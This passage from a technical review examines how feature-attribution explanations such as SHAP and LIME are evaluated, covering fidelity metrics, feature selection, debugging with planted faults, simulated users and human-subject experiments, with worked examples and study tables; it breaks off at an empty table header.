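| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The damaged explanation usually scored better on complexity and sparseness, because noise tends to inflate a few attributions. Neither metric compares the attributions with the model's output, so a good score is not evidence of faithfulness. Only experiments with people can show whether a good score predicts how they respond.

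Infidelity worked under heavy noise but usually scored shuffled explanations above intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling leaves the sizes of the attributions unchanged, and infidelity largely tests size. They also changed inputs by only 0.2 standard deviations. Such small changes favour local slopes over Shapley values, so larger ones might give a different result.

The ranking of the metrics may depend on the kind of damage. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the curves may favour their own metric, which works with curves. It probably favours max-sensitivity too, because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so small input changes cause large jumps in the attributions. A smooth explanation of the wrong model would have no such jumps and could get an excellent score on max-sensitivity.

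## Testing attributions in feature selection, debugging and other computational tasks

To test whether attributions are useful, an evaluator must specify a decision that depends on them, a way to score that decision, and another way to make it. For example, "SHAP finds the important features" could be tested as the claim that a model retrained on the ten features with the largest attributions predicts new cases better than one retrained on ten chosen another way.

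### Selecting features

To test attributions in feature selection, the tester trains a model on part of the data and ranks features by their mean absolute attribution over the training rows. The tester then retrains the model on only the k highest-ranked features and scores it on held-out rows that were not used in the ranking. This score can be compared with the scores from k features chosen by permutation importance or at random. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error rises, which usually takes far less computation than Shapley values. Random choice, repeated many times, shows how well an arbitrary set of k features would do.

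Selecting features by their exact Shapley values can work worse than choosing them at random. Suppose the target is 6x₁ + 2x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are independent and standard normal, and the data also contain x₂, an exact copy of x₁. A model that splits the weight evenly between the copies predicts 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃. The average absolute marginal Shapley values are about 2.4, 2.4 and 1.6, so keeping the top k = 2 features selects x₁ and x₂. Permutation importance selects the same pair, with error increases of 18, 18 and 8. A model retrained on that pair has a mean squared error of 4 because it lacks x₃. Either of the other two pairs would give an error of 0, so random choice averages 1.33. The attributions describe the original model correctly, but they give each feature a separate score, and the value of adding x₂ depends on whether x₁ is already in the set.

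### SAGE and Shapley effects

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) tested two Shapley methods that give each feature a single number for the whole dataset. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) divides the model's predictive performance among the features, and Shapley effects divide the variation in its output. The four datasets had yes/no targets and were synthetic, so the researchers knew which features were relevant. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the rows, with replacement) and selected as many features as were truly relevant. A selection was valid if it matched the relevant features, and a method was reliable if it chose similar sets across the samples.

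They measured reliability with a score by Nogueira and colleagues that corrects for chance agreement. With pⱼ for the share of samples in which the method selects feature j, and k of d features selected each time, the score is approximately

1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / [k(1 − k/d)]

If a method picks two of ten features, always including feature 1 and alternating between features 2 and 3, the score is 1 − 0.5/1.6 = 0.69. Wallsberger and colleagues count scores above 0.75 as excellent. The datasets differ in how many cases of the rarer class they have per feature, a measure of how much data the model has to learn from.

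| Model | Rarer-class cases per feature | Greedy search | Best-subset search | SHAP | SAGE | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.77 | – | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.67 | 0.94 | – | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Boosted trees | 100 | – | – | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Boosted trees | 200 | – | – | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

With 5 cases per feature, greedy search was the most reliable method, but no method consistently found the right features. With boosted trees and 100 cases per feature, the methods almost never found all six relevant features. With 200 cases per feature, SAGE and Shapley effects found all six most of the time, but ranking by average absolute SHAP value rarely did.

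The held-out scores hardly reflected any of this. Wallsberger and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On both boosted-tree datasets, every method had an average AUC of 1.0, including those that nearly always picked a wrong set. A wrong set that predicts this well is still a problem for a researcher looking for the relevant variables, though not for someone who only wants a smaller model.

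The study doesn't compare its selection methods with permutation importance or random choice, so it's unclear how much of the high AUC is due to those methods. Its reliability scores also include sampling noise from the SAGE and Shapley-effect estimates.

### Discarding features with an average attribution of zero

Many researchers average absolute SHAP values and drop the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that dropping a feature can be a mistake even if its exact marginal Shapley value is zero for every row of the data. They found their examples with a linear program, and four data points are enough to show the problem.

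Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model returns x₁ when x₂ is 0 and −3x₁ otherwise. On these points its output always equals x₁. For the input (1, 0), the output averages 0 when no features are known and when only x₂ is known. When only x₁ is known, it averages (1 − 3)/2 = −1, because x₂ is nonzero in half of the rows. When both are known, it is 1. Feature 1 therefore contributes −1 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, which averages to 0, so feature 2 gets all the credit. The same happens with the signs reversed at (−1, 0), and both attributions are 0 at the other two points. Yet dropping feature 1 would remove all ability to predict the output, while a model retrained without feature 2 would predict it just as well.

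The value of −3 comes from mixed inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling each column independently before computing attributions, so that the average includes such inputs. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have two nonzero features. Feature 1's attribution is 2 or −2 in those rows and 0 in the rest, so its average absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.5.

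"How to Safely Discard Features Based on Aggregate SHAP Values" proves that if a feature's absolute SHAP values have a small average over data whose columns have been shuffled independently, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output. The result also holds for KernelSHAP's estimates, even when they are far from the exact Shapley values, so this decision doesn't require a low estimation error. However, a large average doesn't mean that a retrained model would need the feature, because copies of a useful feature can all have large averages even though the retrained model needs only one of them.

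### Planting a fault

One way to test attributions as a debugging tool is to build a fault into a model and check whether the attributions reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with image classifiers, including one that estimates age from X-rays of hands. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, so the model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. To confirm that it had, they added the tag to images the model had put in other age groups. They called a model faulty if the tag moved more than 85% of these images into the pre-puberty group, and normal if the figure was below 10% for every planted signal.

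They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Desired score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
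| Faulty and normal models on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal models on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A developer who suspects the tag can look at tagged images and see that the attribution maps highlight it. But the maps also highlight the tag, less strongly, for a normal model that ignores it, so the developer may raise a false alarm. When the planted signal was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even when the tester knew what to look for.

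Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning in this case. The scores of 0.37 and 0.35 are weak evidence for that, since on the paper's scale they mean that the maps of faulty and normal models look quite different. The maps of two separately trained normal models might differ just as much, but the table doesn't include that comparison. These methods use gradients, so the figures don't apply directly to SHAP.

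Attributions can also be tested on mislabelled training data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained two models, one with the correct label for a training image and one with a wrong label, then compared their attributions for that image. The attributions looked alike for every method tested, so a developer could not have used them to find the mislabelled image.

### Training a classifier to find the fault

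Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a synthetic test, they used the first comparison in the table to score two attribution maps, and an ideal map scored 1.000 while random noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal image classifiers. They used explanations from 70 of each for training and explanations from the remaining 30 of each for testing. The score is the accuracy on these unseen models, so useless explanations score about 50%. The ideal map scored 82% and the random one 51%.

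With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple two-dimensional shapes and at least 98% of the time on images of three-dimensional shapes. It did about as well on three-dimensional images from unrelated classes that lacked the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps for these images that would alert a person.

The attributions therefore contain information about the fault, but the classifier learned from labelled examples of models with the same planted signal. A developer who doesn't know what the fault is can't produce such examples. Training the classifier on one signal and testing it on another would be closer to the developer's situation.

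### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, apply the same idea to any question a user might ask. Their method, SimEvals, trains a program on exactly the information that a participant in an experiment would see. A researcher can screen many explanation methods this way and test only the promising ones on people. The procedure has three steps:

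1. Generate examples. Each one contains the information on display, such as an applicant's features and their SHAP values, together with the correct answer to the user's question.
2. Train a machine-learning model, called the agent, to give the correct answer.
3. Measure the agent's accuracy on new examples, and compare it with the accuracy of an agent that gets no explanation.

The agent performed three tasks. In forward simulation, it predicted the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it said whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third task, it said whether the model was trained on faulty data, in which the ages of 10% of high earners had been replaced with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. For the last two tasks, the agent saw examples from many different models, so it could not memorise how one of them behaved.

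The table compares the agents with people. The forward-simulation results for people come from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. For the other tasks, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recruited 20 people per explanation. These participants practised on 15 examples, so the table shows agents trained on 16 examples where available. In the faulty-data task, each example contained 1,000 rows. GAMs are additive models whose feature contributions can be read directly from the model.

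| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Forward simulation | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Faulty data | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
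| Faulty data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Faulty data | None (prediction only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP was among the best explanations for finding the faulty data, probably because many high earners had their age recorded as exactly 38, which would make the attributions for age jump at that value. The agent needed many rows to notice this, and its accuracy with SHAP fell from 100% to 63% when it saw only one row at a time. For counterfactual reasoning, SHAP was no better than having no explanation. This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that attributions of this kind can fail to show how the output responds to a small change.

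Large differences between agents matched large differences between people, but agents and people had very different accuracies. With SHAP, the agent always detected the faulty data, while people were right about two thirds of the time. An agent's score measures whether the information is present and learnable, not whether a person would notice it, understand it or have the patience to use it. Small differences between agents may not appear in people. LIME raised the agent's accuracy on faulty data by 9 percentage points over the prediction alone, but the corresponding difference between people was not statistically significant.

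Shapley values can also inflate scores in forward simulation, where an agent predicts a model's output. Because of the efficiency axiom, the agent can predict the output just by adding up the values, without learning anything about how the model works. Testers can avoid this by showing explanations for some inputs and asking the agent to predict the outputs for others.

### Inferring effects in the world

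*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that had used SHAP or LIME, mostly SHAP, and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. One paper concluded from a feature's large SHAP values that customers with a high value on that feature were more likely to leave.

To test whether attributions reflect features' true effects, researchers in one study simulated data in which they knew each feature's effect on the target. They checked whether attributions had the same signs as the true effects, ranked the features in the same order, and identified the same top k features. For a neural network with an AUC of 0.93 on a simulated loan dataset with ten features, SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs or ranking. The researchers repeated the test on 100 datasets with independent features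 and no noise in the target. With more than 20 features, SHAP got fewer than half of the signs right on average.

The main reason is that a marginal Shapley value depends on how far the feature is from its mean, even in a linear model with no estimation error. Suppose each call to customer support raises the risk of leaving by 2 percentage points, and the average customer makes 3 calls. A customer with 6 calls has an attribution of +6 points, and one with 1 call has −4. Both numbers are correct, but someone who took −4 to mean that calls make customers stay would be wrong. When a feature is distributed symmetrically about its mean, this reading gets the direction of the effect wrong for half of all customers. The sign test therefore detects a misreading of SHAP values, which describe how a customer differs from the average.

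Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. In the example, this gives 2 for both customers. On the loan data, it raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. But the division can magnify small errors. If a feature's value is only 0.1 above the mean, an error of 0.1 in the attribution becomes an error of 1 in the effect.

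Other errors come from the model. In one simulation, being married raises an applicant's chance of approval. John, a simulated applicant, is married and therefore above the average on this feature, so a correct linear model would give it a positive attribution, but SHAP gave it a negative one. Marriage also made a cosigner more likely, and a network can predict well while splitting the credit wrongly between two related features. Even with an AUC of 0.99, the divided attributions had the wrong sign for some features.

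Even with a correct slope, the company would not know what to do. Customers may call support because the product has failed, and then leave for the same reason. In that case, discouraging calls would not keep them. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and then testing these separately. For example, the company could offer extra help to a random group of customers and check whether they leave less often than the rest.

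### Task performance at different budgets

Goldwasser and Hooker note that the SHAP software's default budget for KernelSHAP is 2d + 2,048 coalitions. This default doesn't depend on what the user plans to do with the attributions. To test whether a larger budget is worthwhile, a tester can hold the model and data fixed, vary the budget, and record both the task score and the estimation error.

In the three-feature example, the exact attributions are (7, 2, 3). Suppose the task is to keep the one or two features with the highest estimates, and the score is the model's output when only those features are present. Selecting by the exact attributions gives a score of 4 for one feature and 10 for two.

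| Arrival orders sampled | Mean squared error | Average score, one feature | Average score, two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.96 | 9.31 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

Using 100 orders instead of 10 cuts the error by a factor of ten in both tasks. The score for keeping one feature rises by only 1%, because feature 1 already leads by a wide margin. The score for keeping two rises by 7%, because features 2 and 3 are close.

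Published tests of this relationship are rare. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) selects features using only the sign of a quantity derived from the Shapley value. The paper reports that 100 random samples were enough, because taking more did not change the signs. Features whose quantity is close to zero would need more samples to settle the sign.

*Local Shapley* (2026) values training rows instead of features. Its test adds rows to an empty training set, most valuable first, and retrains the model at each step. In one setting, the local values had only a moderate correlation with ordinary Shapley values, yet selecting data with them worked at least as well. The paper explains that selection depends on finding the most influential rows, so errors in the size of the values matter less. But the local method also changes which coalitions count, so the result doesn't isolate the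 effect of estimation error.

In a third case, *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a model that computes Shapley values and makes its prediction from them. The paper varies the sampling budget directly, retraining the model with 1 to 128 sampled coalitions per training example, and measures its AUC and its agreement with the true Shapley values. The number of samples had little effect on either measure, and one per example was enough for effective training, probably because the noise partly averages out over many examples. Since the accuracy of the Shapley values barely changed, the experiment can't show how much a large estimation error would harm the predictions.

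Some studies use "effectiveness" to mean something closer to estimation error. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) converts estimated and exact values into shares of their totals and adds up the differences. As printed, its formula always gives zero, because both sets of shares add up to 1, so the researchers presumably used absolute differences. The study finds that larger errors can distort the shares. That matters when the shares determine payments, but the measure doesn't show whether a model trained on the selected data would predict worse.

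The question matters most in practice when each evaluation requires training a new model. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by choosing each coalition to evaluate by how much it should reveal about the Shapley values, given the results so far. The paper reports more accurate estimates than existing methods when few evaluations are possible. For feature selection, the benefit depends on how many of the corrected errors would have changed which features the user keeps.

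## Testing whether explanations help people

A fraud analyst can ignore an explanation, misread it or trust it too much, unlike a feature-selection program, which uses every attribution it gets. Few experiments compare people's decisions with and without explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies that used explainable AI. Almost half didn't evaluate the explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

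### Designing the experiment

Participants should make the decision that the explanation is meant to improve, on cases where the researchers know the right answer. Past card payments work well, because banks eventually learn which ones were fraudulent. Simplified substitute tasks cost less to run, but they can mislead. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that results on substitute tasks did not predict results on real decisions. Participants should also have about as much expertise as the eventual users, since a student and a professional analyst may need different help from the same bar chart of Shapley values.

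The control group should see the same cases and predictions, but no explanations. If it doesn't see the predictions either, any improvement may come from the predictions alone. Researchers should randomly assign which cases come with an explanation and randomise the order of the cases, because people get faster with practice. Another condition could show explanations taken from different cases. If these worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would come from having an explanation on the screen, not from its content.

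The obvious measures are accuracy and time. Researchers need to measure confidence separately, because it only helps if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. To measure understanding, researchers can ask participants to predict the model's output for new cases. They also need to count how often people follow the model's wrong predictions, since this number can change even when overall accuracy doesn't.

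Suppose people without explanations follow 85% of a model's right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. Whether their accuracy rises or falls depends on what share of the model's predictions in the test are wrong.

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
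|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 80% |
| 25% | 76.25% | 76.25% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 57.5% |

In general, if explanations raise the share of right predictions that people follow by a, and the share of wrong ones by b, accuracy changes by

(1 − e)a − eb

where e is the model's error rate on the test cases. With an error rate of 20%, the explanations appear to help, although people would do just as well by accepting every prediction. Many experiments include extra wrong predictions so that there are enough of them to study. Their results can then have the opposite sign from what would happen in normal use, unless the researchers report the two following rates separately.

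### How many decisions the experiment needs

Let p₁ be the accuracy without explanations and p₂ the accuracy with them. The number of decisions needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 70% to 75%, n is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250. A rise of half that size, to 72.5%, would take about 5,100 decisions per condition.

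These numbers are correct only if decisions are independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each person makes m decisions, with a correlation of ρ between them, the required n grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 25 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 2.2, so each condition needs 2,750 decisions from 110 people instead of 1,250 from 50. A within-subjects design, in which everyone works both with and without explanations, needs fewer people because differences in general skill cancel out. It still needs a reasonable number of people, because an explanation may help some more than others.

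An experiment that is too small may find no significant effect even if the explanation is useful. To show that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes it.

### An audit of eight Shapley definitions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, compared eight definitions of the Shapley value with a no-explanation control. In their randomised within-subjects experiment, 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and real card payments. The researchers used a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model for each dataset. They produced the attributions with an amortised explainer, a neural network trained separately for each definition.

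Participants saw the model's risk score, its percentile, the raw features and a bar chart of the four largest attributions. Short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" described the same attributions. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The screen looked the same for every definition.

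The researchers analysed the results with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that account for the similarity between decisions made by the same person. The models also adjusted for the dataset, the type of predictive model, the uncertainty and error of its prediction, and the participant's experience. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the odds of a correct decision rise from 2.33 to 3, which is an odds ratio of 3/2.33 = 1.29.

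The table compares accuracy and confidence with the control, and clarity with the average explanation. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Definition | Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | Feature means | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
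| Uniform | Random values within fixed limits | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Random rows | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Rows similar to the case | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a target output | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
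| Filtered conditional | Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |

No definition reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful gain. Five of them include an odds ratio of 1.29, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, and seven include 0.80, equivalent to a fall from 70% to 65%. With these standard errors, the experiment had 80% power only to detect an odds ratio of about 1.7 or more, equivalent to a rise from 70% to at least 80%. Splitting the reviews equally over the nine conditions would give 415 each, a third of the 1,250 needed to detect a five-point rise.

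Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also report no meaningful effect on review time, but their estimates suggest that some explanations slowed people down. Compared with the control, the median review took 16% longer with the zero-baseline explanation and 11% longer with the uniform one. The fastest reviews took 29% longer with the zero-baseline explanation and 17% longer with the joint-marginal one.

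### What the confidence results show

All eight odds ratios for the effect of explanations on confidence are above 1, but only four of the intervals exclude 1. The audit's summary nevertheless describes the increase as consistent. Three of the four effects whose intervals exclude 1, those for the mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual definitions, remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons. These effects are substantial. If 30% of control decisions had strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise this to about 40%. The experiment found no clear rise in confidence for the marginal definition, which interventional TreeSHAP computes.

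Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. The concern is reasonable, but the audit doesn't report whether explanations made people follow more wrong predictions. It found that the odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the error in the model's score grew, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Some of that drop probably comes from people following bad scores, and some from cases that are hard for both people and models. The estimate combines all conditions, so it doesn't measure the effect of explanations. A rise in confidence also isn't always harmful, since participants who had been too unsure of good decisions would have become better calibrated.

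Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, while two thirds already knew about Shapley values, so the results mainly describe technically experienced people, most of whom knew little about the subject of the cases. The analysis estimates how professionals differed from the other participants overall, but not whether explanations helped professionals more or less than the others.

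Feedzai sells fraud-detection software, so its obvious commercial bias would be towards finding that explanations improve accuracy, but the audit did not find this. The team released the measurements from all 3,735 reviews, so outsiders can check the statistics. They can't repeat the part of the experiment that used card-payment data, because those data are private.

### Differences in estimation error

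The audit deliberately varied the definition of the Shapley values and was meant to keep the computation equally good throughout, but its quality still differed between definitions. The amortised explainer's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run in 90% of cases for the zero-baseline and filtered conditional definitions, 80% for marginal values, 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones.

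The two definitions with the largest effects on confidence therefore had the least accurate estimates. Participants may have found those definitions convincing, or the errors may have happened to produce convincing charts. Estimation error is less likely to explain why participants' accuracy didn't improve, because it didn't improve with the two best-estimated definitions either.

A direct test of whether estimation error matters to people would show them the same cases with Shapley values under a single definition, estimated with either a small or a large computing budget. If the chart shows only the four largest attributions, people would not see many of the errors. Researchers could include enough cases where the two estimates produce different charts, then report how rare such cases are in normal use.

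### Comparing offline metrics with people's responses

In the audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether metrics that need no participants can predict how people will respond. For each case, they computed metrics such as deletion and insertion scores, sensitivity to small changes, and sparsity. They then used these to predict clarity and confidence, adjusting for case difficulty and the participant's experience. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with either response.

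The averages for each definition show the same mismatch. The zero baseline had the best deletion score, but its explanations were the most likely to confuse people. The filtered conditional definition gave the sparsest explanations and had the best insertion score, but the clarity of its explanations was also well below average. People found the joint-marginal explanations clearest, although these had middling sparsity and one of the lowest insertion scores.

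Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, which contradicts the common belief that people prefer explanations with fewer important features. However, the interface always displayed four bars, so a sparse explanation was no shorter to read and may just have had one long bar and three tiny ones. To test whether people prefer short explanations, the researchers would have had to vary the number of bars.

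The comparison covers clarity and confidence, but not accuracy, so it can't show whether any metric predicts better decisions. It also includes only explanations that somebody might realistically use. A metric that detects scrambled attributions could still help reject broken software, even if it doesn't predict which of eight working versions people will find clear.

### Fraud analysts and paper matching

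Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, summarise an earlier experiment they ran at Feedzai with Amarasinghe and colleagues. Professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some reviews included an explanation from SHAP, LIME or Tree Interpreter, another attribution method, while the control showed only the transaction and the model's score. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions.

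This makes it less likely that the 2026 audit found no improvement merely because most of its participants were not analysts. But the two studies are not independent, because Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai worked on both, as well as on an evaluation of explanations that Jesus and colleagues published in 2021. No team unconnected to Feedzai has yet confirmed the result on another firm's transactions.

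A plausible reason for the lack of improvement is that an attribution adds no new evidence about whether a payment is fraudulent. It is calculated from the model and the case, both of which the analyst already has in some form. It can help only by drawing attention to evidence the analyst would have missed, or by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant. An experienced analyst with the full transaction on the screen may gain little from either.

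Chen and Talwalkar describe a second experiment that supports this explanation. It simulated the work of matching submitted papers to reviewers at a conference. Participants read a summary and chose the best match from several articles, sometimes with passages highlighted. Those who saw highlights from SHAP and other general methods mostly thought them useful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP failed to highlight the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right article from the others.

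The researchers then designed highlights for this task, marking passages in each article that resembled the summary. These did improve decisions, compared with both the general methods and the scores alone. The highlights point to the evidence people need for their decision, which may be why they worked, but they don't explain the model. The task was simplified, and the researchers planned further tests in more realistic conditions.

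### False understanding

People may also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people typically think they understand a bicycle or a crossbow until someone asks them to explain how it works. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in SHAP users without a technical background.

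Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest with seven features. The colour of each cell showed whether that feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, and by how much. Participants could load more applications or change the values in an invented one. Forty participants worked with a moderator present, and 107 others took part online without one. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

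| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 online. Guessing would give about 1.86, so they had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested. Those who thought aloud noticed that features interacted but often misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, overlooking the effect of another feature.

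In the moderated group, the rating fell when participants tried to write down what they knew, as the theory predicts. The online group's rating hardly changed until participants saw their scores, and then it fell. This later drop is weaker evidence of an illusion specific to SHAP, since poor results on any test would probably lower people's opinion of their knowledge. The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 could also be due to the extra time everyone spent with the model between the two ratings.

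Chromik and colleagues did not give the questions to a group that had seen only predictions, so their experiment can't show whether SHAP improved real understanding, worsened it or had no effect. It does show that a rating taken straight after people explore an explanation is a poor measure of what they know. The questions were also about the whole model, but each set of Shapley values describes one prediction, so participants had to work out general rules from a limited number of examples.

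### Following right and wrong advice

Spillner and colleagues recorded what people thought before they saw any advice, so they could count how often the advice changed people's minds. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written description of each feature's importance. The bar charts and written descriptions used SHAP values.

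People's accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. These figures combine all four groups, including the one without explanations, so the increase reflects the value of the AI's suggestions. Even with those suggestions, people were no more accurate than the AI alone.

Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants given this test missed the instruction. The AI's suggestion on that case matched everyone's first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that confirmed their first choice as on those that didn't.

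Participants switched to the AI's suggestion 43% of the time when it differed from their own answer. Compared with no explanation, written explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals of about 2 to 22 and 1.2 to 21. An explanation that helped people judge the AI's advice would make them switch more often when the advice was right and less often when it was wrong.

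| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| No experience with AI, written explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI, written explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The written explanations persuaded people without experience of AI whether or not the advice was good. Experienced people who saw bar charts followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Spillner and colleagues only describe these subgroup figures and did not test the differences between them, so the figures are more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for testing one.

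The cause of the extra switching is also uncertain. The groups with bar charts and written explanations took part in a later round than the group without explanations, and the researchers had replaced the AI system between rounds. Some of the difference could therefore come from different suggestions or different participants. A new experiment could resolve this by randomly assigning people to all the conditions at once.

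Asking people for a first choice may itself change their behaviour. Participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change their minds. Spillner and colleagues describe another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people think before they accepted advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked it less.

### Gains from other kinds of explanation

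Some experiments have found that people make better decisions when given explanations. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, cite a stock-trading study in which feature-importance and rule-based explanations both improved performance, but only when the AI was accurate. In their own experiment, 179 people judged four loan applications, two with right predictions and two with wrong ones. They decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation.

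One group saw feature importance from LIME, another saw if-then rules, and a third saw counterfactuals, which describe changes to the application that would alter the prediction. The table combines people who were told the model was 96% accurate with people who were told it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same.

| Explanation | Correct decisions before, out of 4 | Correct decisions after, out of 4 | Satisfaction |
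|---|---|---|---|
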